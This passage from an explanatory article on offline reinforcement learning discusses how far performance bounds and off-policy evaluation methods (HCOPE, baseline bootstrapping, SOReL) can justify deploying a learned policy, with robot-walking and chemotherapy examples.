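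Li and colleagues suggest a measure of how much a dataset helps in this way. They train a policy on each of the three wrong rewards, find the lowest true return among these policies, and divide the optimal return by the gap between the optimal and lowest returns. If the optimal return is 100, the measure is 5 when the lowest return is 80 and 1 when it is 0. A high benchmark score on a dataset with a measure of 5 is weak evidence that the algorithm maximised anything.

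### A real robot and real patients

Li, Krause and Hutter recorded about an hour of walking, or 180,000 transitions, on a real ANYmal D robot. A controller that could already walk received random speed commands, and software rejected any command that would have taken the robot outside a safety boundary. They trained a policy from real recordings alone, without a physics simulator, and a video shows it controlling the robot. To their knowledge, this was the first walking policy learned with a model from offline data alone to run successfully on hardware.

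This result shows that penalised training in a learned model can produce a policy that works, but the decision to run the policy did not rest on a lower bound. A research robot can be allowed to fall, so trying the policy is a reasonable way to find out how good it is. The recordings contained no falls or collisions, and Li, Krause and Hutter say the method benefits from this because the penalty keeps the policy within a narrow range of good behaviour. This effect looks much like the survival instinct described in offline reinforcement learning.

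In medicine, a policy needs to be justified before it is tried on patients. In *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, Shiranthika (2021) applied CQL and MOPO to the records of colon cancer patients, aiming to help junior oncologists choose doses. The evaluation compares the recommended doses with those the patients received, and tracks training scores such as the model's prediction error and the critic's estimate of value at the start of treatment.

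None of these is a lower bound on how a patient would fare. Close agreement with the doses given shows that the policy imitates the oncologists. Where their doses differ, the policy's could be better or worse, and the comparison doesn't show which. The critic's estimate is on the right scale, but it isn't guaranteed to lie below the true value.

### What a true bound would still leave out

Suppose that someone did obtain a valid bound, well above the old policy's return. It would still concern an average. Take the heat pump that works with probability 0.9 and is then worth 9. Its return is 8.1, and a perfect bound would also be 8.1, but one house in ten gets no heating at all. In general, if returns lie between 0 and 9 and the average is at least L, the share of runs that earn nothing can be as high as

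(9 − L)/9

To limit that share to one run in a thousand, L must be at least 8.991. The theorems' allowances for model error are far too large for a bound to get that close to the maximum. A 95 per cent confidence level doesn't help, because it refers to the draw of the dataset and not to the share of runs that go well.

One remedy is to compute a second bound with a different reward, such as −1 for every hour the house is below freezing. Negating a lower bound on that return gives an upper bound on the expected discounted number of freezing hours. If u bounds the total variation distance, the same u works for both rewards because it depends only on the dynamics. Another remedy is to filter the data. "Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports a preliminary experiment on a safety benchmark that removed every transition with a safety cost and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms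 on the rest. The policies mostly incurred low costs, except on tasks where the robot had to move in a circle.

A lower bound is also useful for deployment only if the reward measures what the owner wants. When Singh scored his policies with the reward used in training, two of the most damaged models ranked third and fourth out of nine. Their policies never fell because they stood still, and they scored 9.9 and 9.7, more than the 9.4 from a model whose policies walked badly. A valid lower bound on this reward could have led an owner to deploy a robot that doesn't move.

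The environment may also change after the data were collected. If every transition probability shifts by at most 0.001 in total variation, then at γ = 0.99, by Lobel and Parr's formula, the return could fall by up to 9 on a scale from 0 to 100. An old bound of 60 then guarantees only 51. To make this correction, the owner would have to know the size of the change, which can't be estimated from data collected before it. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of this problem. He trained on simulated robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual mass and damping, then tested at the usual values, which lie within the training range, and at double those values, where success depends on extrapolation.

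Finally, the theorems assume that the recorded state contains everything that matters for what happens next. Jeen's tests with noisy or missing observations show how agents without a memory can misidentify their state. A memory of recent observations helps an agent infer facts that the history reveals, such as that a door has been open for an hour, but not facts that don't affect the readings until it is too late, such as a corroded pipe. A bound computed from incomplete states may be false, and inspecting the bound would not reveal the error.

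### Certifying one finished policy

Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy needs a bound for that policy only, not for every policy the optimiser might choose. If they set aside part of the data before training, the finished policy doesn't depend on that part, so they can use it to evaluate the policy with ordinary statistics.

High-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Thomas and colleagues developed in 2015, works this way and needs no dynamics model. It takes each recorded trajectory and multiplies its return by the ratio

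w = [π(a₀|s₀)/π_b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] × …

which measures how much more likely the new policy π was to choose those actions than the old policy π_b. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out. If π_b sometimes takes every action that π might take, the average of these weighted returns is, in expectation, exactly J(π). A few of them may be enormous, which makes the usual confidence limits useless. But if rewards are never negative, cutting every weighted return off at some maximum can only lower the average, so a lower confidence limit on the reduced average is also a lower bound on J(π).

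The method can require a very large number of trajectories. Suppose the old thermostat chose between two settings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the new one uses 0.2 and 0.8. The average of w² is then 3.25 after one step and 3.25ʰ after h steps. As a rule of thumb, this is how many trajectories from the old policy carry as much information as one from the new policy. After ten steps it is about 131,000. If the new policy's probabilities are instead 0.7 and 0.3, it is only about 430 after 100 steps. The method is therefore practical for short tasks and small changes in policy.

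The calculation also requires the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. A thermostat that always did the same thing in the same state provides no information about any other action. Hidden state that affects only the outcomes doesn't invalidate the bound, because the calculation doesn't use the dynamics. But if something unrecorded also influenced the old policy's actions, as the wood stove did, the action probabilities in the formula are wrong, which makes the bound wrong too.

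Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (Laroche and colleagues, 2019) gives a guarantee relative to the old policy. If a state-action pair appears in the log fewer times than a threshold, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the old one. It optimises only over the remaining actions. For example, if the log has three records of the boiler being off in frost, and three is below the threshold, the new thermostat leaves it off in frost as rarely as the old one did. If there are finitely many states and the threshold is high enough, the new policy is, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the old one.

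"High enough" means very high here, because the proof relies on the same kind of count-based limits that made MOPO's bound useless even with 10,000 visits to every state-action pair. The rule is still sensible at much lower thresholds, but the guarantee then provides no useful assurance.

An estimate of the old policy's return from the log can turn a guarantee of improvement over that policy into a lower limit on the new policy's return. Given 1,000 independent trajectories with returns between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality puts a 95 per cent lower limit on the old policy's return 0.39 below their average. The same step works for ARMOR when the reference policy produced the data. If the improvement guarantee also holds with 95 per cent confidence, both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

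Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) aim for an accurate estimate of a policy's return rather than a low one. Their method, SOReL, trains an ensemble of models to represent the dynamics that are plausible given the data. It trains one policy to do well on average across the models, simulates that policy in each, and reports the median return as its forecast. On simulated robots, the forecast's average error was less than a quarter that of fitted Q evaluation, a standard method that trains a critic for one fixed policy. Once they had calibrated the models, the true return consistently lay within the range of simulated returns.

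This is some of the best direct evidence that offline data can predict a new policy's performance. But a median is not a lower bound, since about half the simulated returns lie below it. The bottom of the range is closer to what a cautious owner wants, but the true return is not guaranteed to be above it. If the networks share an error that inflates returns, the range will be too high.

SOReL also bounds regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. The bound depends on the posterior information loss, the expected divergence of the plausible models from the true dynamics. Under standard regularity conditions, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N transitions, so halving it takes four times the data. Fellows and colleagues describe the information loss as computable from offline data alone. However, the data can only be used to measure it where transitions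 were recorded, and elsewhere the estimate again depends on the models generalising correctly. A regret bound is a suboptimality bound, so it doesn't give a number for the return on its own.

| Method | What it provides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence off-policy evaluation | A lower bound on the return of one fixed policy | Complete, independent trajectories; the old policy's action probabilities; exponentially more trajectories as tasks get longer |
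| Baseline bootstrapping | A return at most slightly below the old policy's | Finitely many states; the old policy's action probabilities; many visits to every pair where the policies differ |
| SOReL | A forecast of the return with a range, and a limit on regret | Individual transitions, from one or several policies; models that generalise correctly beyond them |
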